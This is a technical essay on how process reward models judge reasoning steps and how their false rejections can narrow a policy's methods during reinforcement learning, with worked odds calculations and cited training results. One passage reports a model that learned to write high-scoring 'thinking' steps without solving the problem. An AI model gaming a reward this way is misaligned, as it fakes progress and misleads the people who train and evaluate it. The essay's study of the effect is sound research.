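A verifier can avoid false rejections by accepting almost everything, which would let unfamiliar methods through but also reward mistakes. The low figures in the table therefore don't by themselves show that a PRM can tell valid solutions from flawed ones. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in only 7.4% of flawed solutions, the one trained on a prompted model's labels in 24.7%, and the one trained on human labels in 35.7%.

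The rise in rejections on harder problems is consistent with the second premise but doesn't establish it, because a hard problem may still have a conventional solution.

### PRMs that accept too much

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that the main fault of PRMs is leniency. On PRMBench, they found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. Most steps in PRM800K are correct, so a PRM trained to label each step separately learns to favour positive labels.

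This is good evidence against the idea that PRMs reject anything slightly unusual. But some of the accepted "wrong" steps are valid, because PRMBench counts redundancy as an error. Redundant and circular steps make up just over a quarter of its error labels. Without those two categories, the Qwen PRM's false-acceptance rate would fall to about 62%, which is still high.

Some PRMs reject many correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues report that GenPRM-7B, which writes out its judgements in words, accepted only 52% of correct steps. The Math-Shepherd PRM was about as strict.

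Which error is more common also depends on how often the policy's steps are wrong. If a policy writes 1,000 steps and 950 are correct, a verifier with the Qwen PRM's error rates would reject about 41 correct steps and accept about 35 wrong ones. False acceptances outnumber false rejections only when more than about 6% of steps are wrong. As a policy improves, false rejections therefore make up a growing share of the verifier's mistakes.

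Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to score a correct next step above an incorrect one in the same position. It reduced false acceptances on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but false rejections rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. If steps were rejected independently, the chance that a valid 14-step solution would have at least one step rejected would rise from 46% to 85%. The Multi-Solution score dropped only from 99.7 to 98.7 by the last stage of training, so most of the extra rejections were of solutions outside that test.

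The ProcessBench results support the same conclusion, although the headings in the PRISM results table conflict with the text. On the most plausible reading, the share of fully correct solutions that the PRM rejected rose from 3.6% to 6.2% on grade-school problems and from 14.5% to 27.4% on OlympiadBench.

The way PRISM's training data was built could put unusual solutions at a disadvantage. To create more examples of bad steps, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from a solution and presented them as wrong at an earlier point, which increased the training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. They acknowledge that such a step may be mathematically valid and merely early, such as the final root of a quadratic given before the simplifications. A solver who went straight from the quadratic in *a* to a = x² + x + 1, skipping the discriminant, would be making this kind of jump.

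Agrawal and colleagues also discarded pairs in which the PRM already scored the incorrect step above the correct one, as too difficult to learn from reliably. But a valid step that the PRM scores far too low is likely to end up in such a pair, so the procedure drops examples that could have corrected a false rejection.

### Why an average rejection rate can mislead

Agrawal and colleagues consider false rejections the less serious error, and for choosing among finished solutions they offer a proof. Suppose a share p of the sampled solutions is correct, the verifier accepts every correct solution, and it also accepts a share f of the incorrect ones. If the system picks one of the accepted solutions, the probability that it is correct approaches

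p / (p + (1 − p)f)

as the number of samples grows. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.5, the limit is 0.46, and further sampling cannot raise it. If the verifier instead makes only false rejections, the probability approaches 1, because sooner or later it accepts a correct solution.

The proof assumes that every correct solution has the same average chance of rejection, which contradicts the second premise. Suppose a verifier accepts every solution of the 1981 equation that factors the quartic and rejects every one that solves for *a*. If 5% of the correct solutions solve for *a*, the verifier's false-rejection rate is only 5%, yet it will never select that method. Accuracy on this equation does not suffer, but on a problem that only the rejected method can solve, the verifier would reject every correct solution, and more samples would not help.

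Agrawal and colleagues also used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, once with the original PRM and once with the PRISM version. The policy trained with the stricter PRM was more accurate on grade-school problems (42.5% against 31.2%) and slightly more accurate on MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%), but slightly less accurate on olympiad problems (4.0% against 5.0%). More false rejections evidently did not prevent improvement on the easier problems. They did not measure how many methods either policy used.

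### Rare correct solutions

In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, the PRM gave its highest score to a valid solution even though correct solutions were rare. The task was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and only 0.1% of the model's attempts reached the right answer, or about two of the 1,860 solutions sampled per problem. The top-scored solution applied several trigonometric identities in an order that is far from obvious.

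This case is stronger evidence than an ordinary success because the PRM had no common correct solution to choose. It had to score a rare one above more than 1,800 failures. But the researchers chose the example by hand, and the solution used standard identities in a rare sequence.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" also tested its PRM on recent school and competition exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics. Given 100 solutions per question, the PRM picked one with a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. So the PRM also worked on new questions and on subjects outside its training data. But exam questions like these usually have conventional solutions, so the result may not show how the PRM treats unconventional ones.

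A verifier can also reject many correct steps and still select well, as long as it scores wrong solutions lower than correct ones. Song and colleagues had PRMs choose among eight solutions to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench. The Math-Shepherd PRM, which rejected almost half of the correct steps in PRMBench, chose a correct answer slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%).

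### Preference for familiar text

The most direct measurements of a familiarity bias concern whole answers to general requests. In *Verbalized Sampling*, published in 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues modelled a person's rating of an answer as its true quality plus a bonus for typical text:

rating = quality + α × log-probability of the answer

The probability comes from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, and matched the answers in each pair for correctness. People tended to rate the more predictable answer in a pair as more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference for predictable answers.

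Language models show a similar tendency when they act as judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka and colleagues found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text to which the models assigned high probability, whether or not the judging model had written it.

These findings apply to step verifiers only by inference. Predictable text is often clearer, so the raters may have been rewarding clarity. A solution's wording can also be predictable when its method is rare, or the reverse. Labellers for PRM800K followed detailed rules about correctness, which may leave less room for taste than general helpfulness ratings do.

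When PRMs choose among candidate solutions, they tend to favor ones with similar underlying reasoning. Some of this similarity might appear even if a verifier judged only correctness, because correct solutions to the same problem often resemble one another.

A direct test of the second premise would use pairs of valid solutions to the same problem, one using a common method and one using a rare method, with similar length and difficulty. PRMBench varies the presentation of solutions and ProcessBench varies the difficulty of problems, but neither isolates the rarity of the method. If a verifier rejected 10% of the common solutions and 20% of the rare ones, about 200 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

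## How reinforcement learning turns rejected steps into abandoned methods

A verifier's false rejections affect a policy only through the reward, so the harm they do depends on how training changes the policy after a low score. The narrowing argument's third premise is about this change. For one common training objective, an exact formula gives the optimal policy and shows which rejections remove most of a method's probability.

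### The policy that training aims for

Developers often train a policy to earn a high average reward while paying a penalty for leaving the reference model. The quantity to maximise is

average R(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here x is the problem, y is a complete solution and R(x, y) is its reward. The policy generates y with probability π(y|x), and the reference model generates it with probability π_ref(y|x). The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over solutions generated by the policy, and it is zero only when the two models give every solution the same probability. β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

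The policy that maximises this quantity is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, divide the right-hand side by Z(x), its sum over all possible solutions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing the reward in terms of π* turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

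Z(x) cancels when we compare two solutions to the same problem:

new odds = original odds × exp((R₁ − R₂)/β)

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

Suppose the reference model uses a conventional method nine times for every use of an unfamiliar one, and both always give the correct answer. An outcome reward gives both a score of 1, so the reward gap is zero and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Dymetman shows that when the reward is binary and β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the reference model with its wrong solutions removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. *SAGE* (2026) treats the same formula as a limitation, because a correct method that starts out rare stays rare.

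### One error rate, three results

In this example, a step verifier supplies the reward. Each solution has ten valid steps and earns 1 if the verifier accepts all ten, and 0 otherwise. The verifier accepts 99% of conventional steps and 90% of unfamiliar ones. β is 0.1 and the original odds are again 9 to 1. We assume that the policy uses only these two methods, can write each in many versions, and reaches π* in training. The result then depends on how the verifier's rejections are distributed.

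In the first case, verdicts on different steps are independent, but each solution has a fixed verdict. A trained PRM normally works like this, since it gives the same text the same score every time. It accepts 0.99¹⁰, or 90.44%, of the conventional solutions and 0.90¹⁰, or 34.87%, of the unfamiliar ones. Training can then find the accepted versions of each method and write those. The weight of each method grows by the average of exp(R/β) over its versions, and exp(1/0.1) is about 22,026:

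conventional: 0.9044 × 22,026 + 0.0956 ≈ 19,920

unfamiliar: 0.3487 × 22,026 + 0.6513 ≈ 7,681

The new odds are 9 × 19,920 / 7,681, or about 23 to 1.

In the second case, the verifier draws new verdicts every time it checks a solution, as a prompted language model may do if it samples its judgements. Within a method, no version of a solution then has an advantage over another, so the comparison depends on the average reward, which is 0.904 for the conventional method and 0.349 for the unfamiliar one. The odds in favour of the conventional method become 9 × exp(0.556/0.1), or about 2,300 to 1.

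In the third case, the verifier always accepts nine of the unfamiliar method's steps and always rejects the essential tenth step. The average acceptance rate is still 90%, but every version earns 0. With fixed verdicts for the conventional method, the odds become 9 × 19,920, or about 180,000 to 1.

| Reward | Odds after training | Share of the unfamiliar method | Chance that 64 rollouts include it |
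|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 9 to 1 | 10% | 99.9% |
| Steps accepted, fixed verdicts | 23 to 1 | 4.1% | 93% |
| Steps accepted, verdicts redrawn | 2,300 to 1 | 0.04% | 2.7% |
| Key step always rejected | 180,000 to 1 | 0.0006% | 0.04% |

The verifier rejects one unfamiliar step in ten in all three cases, so its error rate alone does not determine whether the method survives. A method disappears when the rejection is systematic and no version of the method passes. If the verdicts are fixed but 1% of the unfamiliar solutions pass, the odds against it are about 810 to 1 instead of 180,000 to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every option's probability above zero, but this guarantee still allows odds of 180,000 to 1 against a method.

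The value of β matters much more in the last two cases than in the first:

| β | Fixed verdicts | Verdicts redrawn | Key step always rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 23 to 1 | 2,300 to 1 | 180,000 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 23 to 1 | 9.7 million to 1 | 590 billion to 1 |

These values of β do not apply directly to GRPO, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, but the same pattern holds. Once the policy concentrates on accepted versions, the main effect of lowering β further is to magnify any difference in reward that no version can avoid.

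Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general form of this result in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. The best policy puts almost all its probability on one strategy if the gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β. In the example, the conventional method reaches a 99% share when its reward is only 0.24 higher.

The first case also assumes that the policy can learn which versions the verifier accepts. But an update that discourages one solution can also discourage similar ones, because neural networks don't adjust the probability of each solution separately. Huang and colleagues measured this with correct solutions to MATH-500 problems, which a second model had sorted by method. Updates on one solution affected solutions with the same method much more positively than solutions with different methods. Rejecting one version of the quadratic in *a*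 might therefore make an accepted version less likely too. If the policy could change only how often it uses each method, and not which versions it writes, fixed verdicts would also give odds of 2,300 to 1.

A developer can limit this effect by keeping the outcome reward and adding a small step bonus. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a solution earns another 0.1 if the verifier accepts every step. The rewards for two correct solutions then differ by at most 0.1, so with β = 0.1 the odds in favor of the conventional method cannot rise above about 24 to 1, even if the verifier rejects the unfamiliar method every time.

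### When the score rewards familiarity

A verifier may accept unfamiliar steps and still score them a little lower. Suppose the reward for a solution has the same form as the model of human ratings in *Verbalized Sampling*:

R = r + α · log π_ref(y|x),

where r depends only on validity and α is again the strength of the preference for probable text. Since exp((α/β) · log π_ref) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

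π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r/β).

Training raises the original odds between two valid solutions to the power 1 + α/β. Odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1 when α is half of β, 81 to 1 when α equals β, and 729 to 1 when α is twice β. Because the effect depends on the ratio, a weak preference for familiar text (a small α) can have a large effect if the penalty (β) is also weak. The α that researchers measured in helpfulness ratings is on a different reward scale, so it can't be used in this example without conversion.

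The exponent applies to the probability of each individual solution, so it doesn't always apply to the odds between methods. The odds become 81 to 1 if both methods have the same number of versions and each conventional version is nine times as probable as each unfamiliar one. If the conventional method is more common only because it has nine times as many versions, all as probable as the unfamiliar ones, the odds stay at 9 to 1. In a long solution, wording can also change the log-probability far more than the choice of method does, since odds of 9 to 1 are a difference of only 2.2, which a few unusual phrases could outweigh.

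A bonus for rarity has the opposite effect. With α = −β/2, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1. Some developers change the objective for a similar purpose. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) rescales rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions.

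### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

A developer who trains with a PRM must decide how to combine its step scores. Suppose a conventional solution has ten steps, each scored 0.95, and compare it with two unfamiliar ten-step solutions. One scores 0.95 on nine steps and 0.2 on a key step. The other scores 0.90 on every step. If all versions of a method have the same scores, β is 0.1, and the original odds are 9 to 1, the results are as follows.

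| How the scores combine | One step at 0.2 | All ten steps at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16,000 to 1 | 1,300 to 1 |
| Product | 1,000 to 1 | 110 to 1 |
| Minimum | 16,000 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

The sum and the minimum punish a single low score equally, because both fall by 0.75. They differ when the verifier is slightly doubtful throughout. The sum adds up ten small deductions, while the minimum counts only one. A minimum is therefore kinder to a method that looks mildly odd from beginning to end. (A sum also covers a wider range of values, so a developer might pair it with a larger β, which would reduce the effect.)

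The two rules also differ in whether other steps can make up for a rejected one. Under a sum, the solution with the 0.2 step totals 8.75, against 9.5 for the conventional one. One more accepted step at 0.95 would bring it to 9.70 and put it ahead. Under a minimum, extra steps cannot raise the score. Summing may therefore keep an unfamiliar method from losing out, but it does so by rewarding length. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses for every step can favour longer attempts or delay their end.

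*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a training example in which summing the step scores led the model to write only thinking steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. The paper instead sets the return from any step onward to the lowest score between that step and the end. In the same example, this lowered the probability of every step, with the largest drop for the first incorrect one.

That is the right response when the lowest score marks a real error, but if it is a false rejection, the same rule gives a low return to the unfamiliar step and everything before it. Suppose the switch to solving for *a* scores 0.2 and all other lines score 0.95. The return is 0.2 for the switch and all earlier lines, and 0.95 for the lines after it. The algebra that makes the method succeed keeps its high return, but the policy learns to avoid the step that leads to it.

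### Step rewards that cancel out

Supporters of step scoring have a precise reply. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a certain kind of extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Their method is called potential-based shaping. It assigns each partial solution s a number Φ(s), its potential, and rewards a step from s to s′ with

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

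where γ is the discount on later rewards. This extra reward comes on top of the outcome reward. With γ = 1, the potentials between the beginning and the end cancel. If the potential of every finished solution is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start), whichever method the policy used. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, the result holds whether or not the potential is accurate, and even if it changes during training.

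The result also holds for the penalised objective. If every solution to a problem receives the same extra reward, the extra cancels in Z(x), so two correct methods keep their odds of 9 to 1. If the developer uses a verifier's judgements as potentials, the verifier can therefore be strongly biased against unfamiliar steps without changing the best policy.

The following example has two four-step solutions. Given only the problem, a model finds the answer in 50% of its attempts. The first two rows show its success rate after each step, and the last two show the change from the previous step.

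| Solution and score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, success rate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| Unfamiliar, success rate | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.23 |
| Conventional, change | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar, change | −0.47 | +0.27 | +0.60 | +0.10 | 0.50 |

If success rates serve directly as step rewards, the unfamiliar solution's total reward is 0.97 lower than the conventional solution's. With β = 0.1, the odds against the unfamiliar solution rise from 9:1 to about 150,000:1. If the changes in success rate from step to step serve as rewards instead, the unfamiliar solution loses 0.47 at its first step but regains all of it later. The two solutions then have equal totals, so the odds stay at 9:1.

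*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves this distinction in general. The success rate after a step is a Q-value, the expected final reward if some policy takes the step and then continues as usual. Subtracting the expected reward before the step gives the advantage. The paper proves that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward, because they add up to the final reward minus a constant, as in the table. It also constructs a problem in which the policy that maximises Q-values falls short of the best possible reward by at least a third, on a scale from 0 to 1. The soft completion labels from Math-Shepherd estimate Q-values, so adding them up does not guarantee the same best policy.

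The theorem about advantages also allows for estimation error. It bounds the loss in final reward by

2H · √(C · ε) + optimisation error,

where H is the number of steps and ε is the average squared error of the estimated advantages on the data. C is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a step more often than the data does. Unfamiliar steps make this bound weak. Suppose one step accounts for 1% of the data and its estimate is wrong by 0.5, while all the others are exact. The average squared error is only 0.0025. But a policy that always takes this step would visit it 100 times as often as the data does, so C is at least 100. With ten steps, the bound is at least 10, which says nothing about a reward that cannot exceed 1.

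Potentials avoid this problem because the same estimate that lowers the reward for one step raises it for the next. The errors of a PRM trained to predict each step's advantage separately aren't linked in this way. If it underrates the switch to solving for *a* and scores the following steps correctly, those steps don't make up for the lost reward.

A developer who wants step values to match the penalised objective also needs to adjust the advantages. The value of a partial solution is then β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's continuations. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, success rates of 0.03 and 0.60 give values of 0.65 and 0.95, so the gap shrinks from 0.57 to 0.30. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive step rewards from the penalised objective and estimate them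 by sampling from the initial policy. They report accuracy gains of 1% on grade-school problems and 2–3% on MATH when the PRM chooses among several solutions.

### How step verifiers break these conditions

Most rewards in the earlier examples are not potential differences. A solution that loses its reward because of one rejected step never gets it back, however well it ends. Raw step scores don't cancel when summed, and taking their minimum keeps the worst score to the end. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that bad judgements from a language model can change the optimal policy under such rewards. It recommends using potential differences unless a developer can justify another form.

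Small departures from potential-based shaping can also shift the odds between correct solutions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses potential differences as a bonus for reasoning quality, but the potential does not return to zero when the solution ends. The total for a solution therefore equals the bonus of its final response, so two correct solutions with different bonuses can receive different totals.

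GRPO's step version also departs from the shaping theorem, because it subtracts the group's mean step score from every score. Suppose the starting potential is 0.5 and solutions average ten steps, so the mean shaping reward is −0.05 per step. Subtracting that mean adds 0.05 per step, which puts a 12-step solution 0.1 above a ten-step one before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The shaping reward now favours longer solutions, although the potentials alone would not. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, combines a potential difference with GRPO's normalisation. The paper presents the shaping theorem as an argument that its reward is sound, but does not claim a guarantee for the whole system.

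Because shaping leaves the optimum unchanged, a solution that reaches the right answer through bad steps still earns as much total reward as a sound one. Shaping therefore works for developers who use step scores to speed up learning, but not for those who want the scores to rule out correct answers reached through bad steps.

A weaker condition is enough to keep final answers correct. According to Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every point, each next step that maximises the total of future step rewards also allows the best possible outcome.

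This condition protects outcomes but doesn't preserve every valid method. For the 1981 equation, factoring the quartic and solving for *a* both lead to the right answer, so both are in the second set. If the verifier always rejects the switch to solving for *a*, only factoring remains in the first set. The first set still lies inside the second, so the condition holds even though the policy abandons a valid method. Potential-based shaping gives a stronger guarantee because it keeps the two sets identical.

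The condition fails on a problem that only the rejected method can solve. If the reward requires the verifier to accept every step, the valid solution earns 0, the same as a wrong solution that the verifier rejects. This tie is enough to break the condition, because the policy can produce the wrong solution without losing reward. If the verifier mistakenly accepts a wrong solution, training will push the policy toward it.

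Wu and colleagues also give a safe limit for the error. If the best next step always has an expected outcome at least m higher than any worse step, the condition holds as long as the step rewards misstate each step's value by less than m/2. When only one method works, m can be 1, so the verifier can be wrong by anything less than 1/2. A verifier that always rejects that method is wrong by 1, which is over the limit.

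Their experiments used a task in which an agent calls noisy tools to identify a hidden target and is penalized for each call. The researchers could compute the optimal policy exactly, so they could compare it with the policies learned under each reward. Outcome-trained policies were closest to the optimal planner, while policies rewarded for immediate progress were closest to a rule that looks only one step ahead. A shaped reward kept the policy near the optimal planner.

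The researchers then gave each step increasing credit for later progress. On the test cases that best distinguished the two rules, the trained policies switched from the short-sighted rule to the optimal one at a credit factor between 0.5 and 0.7. Violations of the ordering condition disappeared at a factor between 0.90 and 0.95. An unfamiliar method may suffer in the same way if its purpose becomes clear only several steps later. A small language model with tools described in words showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards. The tasks were simple and the verifiers followed hand-written rules, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to learned verifiers.

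### Why the best policy may stay out of reach

All these results describe the policy that would maximise the objective. A training run may produce a different policy, even when the reward treats valid methods equally. One reason is that the policy may never sample a rare method, but there are several others.

The KL penalty does little to protect rare methods, because it averages only over what the policy itself writes. Suppose the policy stops using the unfamiliar method, which makes up 10% of the reference model's solutions, and keeps everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is then log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.0105. A divergence averaged over the reference model's solutions would be infinite, because the reference model still uses the lost method. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on a method for stabilising reinforcement learning, tracked both divergences.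 Raising β greatly reduced the divergence averaged over the policy's solutions, but the one averaged over the reference model's solutions fell much more slowly. The paper attributes the remaining gap to lost reasoning paths.

A network may also be unable to represent the best policy exactly, in which case training can only produce an imperfect one. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference model's proportions among the valid outputs. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When the penalty weight β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because its gain of five percentage points in validity outweighs its extra divergence from the reference model. Without any penalty, a policy that always writes the same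 correct solution scores as well as one that uses every correct method.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO and two related algorithms tend to concentrate a model on one strategy even with outcome rewards alone. Their theorem applies to a limited stretch of training and assumes particular relations between the learning rate and solution length. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training reinforces together. These groups matched recognisable methods in their tests but need not always do so. If they are right, the outcome-rewarded policy in the example would not stay at 9 to 1 for long.

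Finally, *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) notes that the potential used for shaping may speed up a policy's learning or slow it down. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a guide to reproducing OpenAI's o1 model, cites a finding that shaping with another policy's value estimates did harm.

The unfamiliar solution in the earlier table recovers its loss of 0.47 only if the policy can finish it. Suppose the policy at first succeeds in 3% of attempts after the unfamiliar step and 60% after the conventional one. The unfamiliar step then earns less on average under both an outcome reward and a shaped one. If each update multiplies the odds of choosing the conventional step by exp(0.1 × 0.57), and we ignore the penalty and any improvement in skill, 50 updates raise those odds from 9 to 1 to about 156 to 1. The policy then tries the unfamiliar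 method in only 0.6% of its attempts, so it has few chances to learn how to finish the solution.

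## Training runs with step rewards and what happened to exploration

In theory, a verifier's false rejections can eliminate a valid method or leave it intact, depending on how the developer turns step scores into a reward. Training runs can show which happens in practice, especially when researchers also train the same model on an outcome reward alone. If step rewards narrow a policy, its entropy should fall further than under the outcome reward, or it should solve fewer problems when given a hundred attempts at each, even though it solves as many when given one. Several runs published in 2026 showed the opposite.

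### An agent that kept exploring

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, trained a data analysis agent that writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. It often starts by guessing something, such as the name of a column in a file it has not yet opened. The guess fails, the error message helps the agent find the right name, and the analysis goes on to a correct answer.

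Existing PRMs often gave these early steps low scores, even in solutions that ended correctly. A policy that learned to avoid wrong guesses would explore less, although a low score for a wrong guess is not strictly a false rejection, since the guess is an error. Some PRMs also chose less accurately when they had more candidates. On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, 29.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's choices were correct when it picked among 4 solutions to each problem, but only 24.0% were correct when it picked among 16.

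Qiu and colleagues therefore built DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that runs its own code to check a step. It assigns 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to an error that the agent can learn from and correct, and 0 to an irrecoverable error. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using groups of four rollouts. In one run, the reward depended only on the final answer, while in the other it weighted the final answer and the average step score equally.

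With the outcome reward alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With step scores added, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Pass@3 improved only in the run with step scores. That policy was also more accurate on DABench (78.7%) and TableBench (64.8%).

Adding step scores therefore need not reduce exploration. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary verifiers, because DataPRM gives partial credit for steps that other PRMs reject. Qiu and colleagues compared it with outcome-only training, not with training on another PRM. Part of the difference may also arise because an outcome reward gives no training signal when every rollout in a group has the same outcome, whereas step scores usually still differ. If a policy solves a problem 75% of the time, this happens in about 32% of groups of four rollouts.

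### Credit for unfinished attempts

A policy may be able to start a rare method long before it can finish it. Suppose it tries solving for *a* in 10% of its rollouts on the 1981 equation and completes 3% of those rollouts correctly. A group of 16 rollouts then has an 81% chance of including at least one that tries the method, but only a 5% chance of including one that succeeds with it. An outcome reward treats nearly all the rollouts that try the method as failures. When another rollout in the group succeeds, the update lowers the probability of both the valid switch to solving for *a* and the mistake that followed it.

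Partial credit can protect the method during this period. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents VPPO, which uses a PRM only to find the first error in a failed solution. Every correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a failed solution, the steps before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

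The table below shows the resulting advantages in a group of four, assuming every failed solution is valid for its first half. For comparison, the outcome-only column also omits the division.

| Correct rollouts out of 4 | Outcome only: whole failed solution | VPPO: valid half | VPPO: rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.63 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.31 | −0.81 |

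On hard problems, where most rollouts fail, training makes the valid half of a failed rollout more likely and only the rest less likely, so the policy is more likely to start the method again and try a different continuation. On easy problems, the valid half also becomes less likely, though the drop is smaller than under the outcome reward. For a model already tuned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues set negative advantages in the valid part to zero.

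They also prove that partial credit can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In a simple tree of H reasoning steps with few correct paths, learning a nearly optimal policy takes on the order of 2^H/H samples with an outcome reward, but on the order of H when valid prefixes are rewarded. When H is 20, that is about 52,000 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These benefits depend on the verifier accepting the unfamiliar step. VPPO treats the first step with a PRM score below 0.8 as the first error. If the switch to solving for *a* scores 0.7, VPPO credits only the steps before it and treats the switch as part of the mistake. Partial credit can therefore preserve a rare method that the policy cannot yet finish, but not one that the PRM rejects, unless the policy reaches a correct answer with it.

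Failed solutions contain usable work. In a sample of 3,000 failures, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also took 30 questions from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, and sampled 32 solutions to each. For 8 questions on which all 32 failed, continuing from one of the valid openings led to a correct answer. This comparison favors the openings, because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings gives up to 1,024 further attempts. A policy with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would fail 32 times in a row 91% of the time but succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 95% of the time.

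An earlier paper, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024), rewards a step by how much it raises a second policy's chance of reaching the correct answer. A step that lowers the training policy's own success rate, such as the switch to solving for *a*, can still earn credit. For a second policy that handles quadratics well, the switch might raise the success rate from 40% to 70%, so the step would earn +0.30. The reward depends heavily on the choice of second policy. One that also can't use the method would give the step a negative reward, and one that always finds the answer would give every step a reward of zero.

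Training can also assign credit to steps without a verifier. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a correction for each token from the outcome reward and the penalty for leaving the reference model. (An earlier version called the method PRL.) A token's advantage is the usual outcome advantage minus β times the sum of log(π/π_ref) from that token to the end of the solution.

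This correction works against narrowing. Suppose a policy used the conventional method 90% of the time before training and now uses it 99% of the time, with no change in how it words either method. Where the methods diverge, the correction lowers the advantage of the conventional choice by 0.095β and raises that of the unfamiliar one by 2.3β. But it can raise the unfamiliar method's advantage only when the policy samples that method, which now happens in one of every hundred attempts.

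The correction's effect on AIME 2024 depended on the model. It gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base a pass@16 of 63.9%, compared with 51.3% for GRPO with the usual penalty and 53.1% without any penalty. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base scored 41.1% with the correction and 46.5% with the usual penalty. No verifier judges the steps in these runs, so they show only that a model trained with step-level credit can have a high pass@k.

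### Pass@k with and without step scores

Liu and colleagues compared VPPO with two other ways of adding step scores to an outcome reward. One mixes in the solution's average PRM score, and the other rewards failed solutions based on their share of correct steps. Each cell in the table shows pass@1, then pass@128, as percentages averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned |
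|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.5 / 47.0 | 4.4 / 48.6 | 18.6 / 64.1 |
| Outcome only | 15.4 / 49.9 | 19.1 / 53.3 | 28.1 / 68.1 |
| Outcome and average PRM score | 12.4 / 46.5 | 16.0 / 53.6 | 20.3 / 65.3 |
| Outcome and share of correct steps | 15.6 / 44.4 | 15.9 / 51.2 | 27.2 / 70.2 |
| Outcome and valid prefix (VPPO) | 17.4 / 53.4 | 20.5 / 59.9 | 29.5 / 70.6 |

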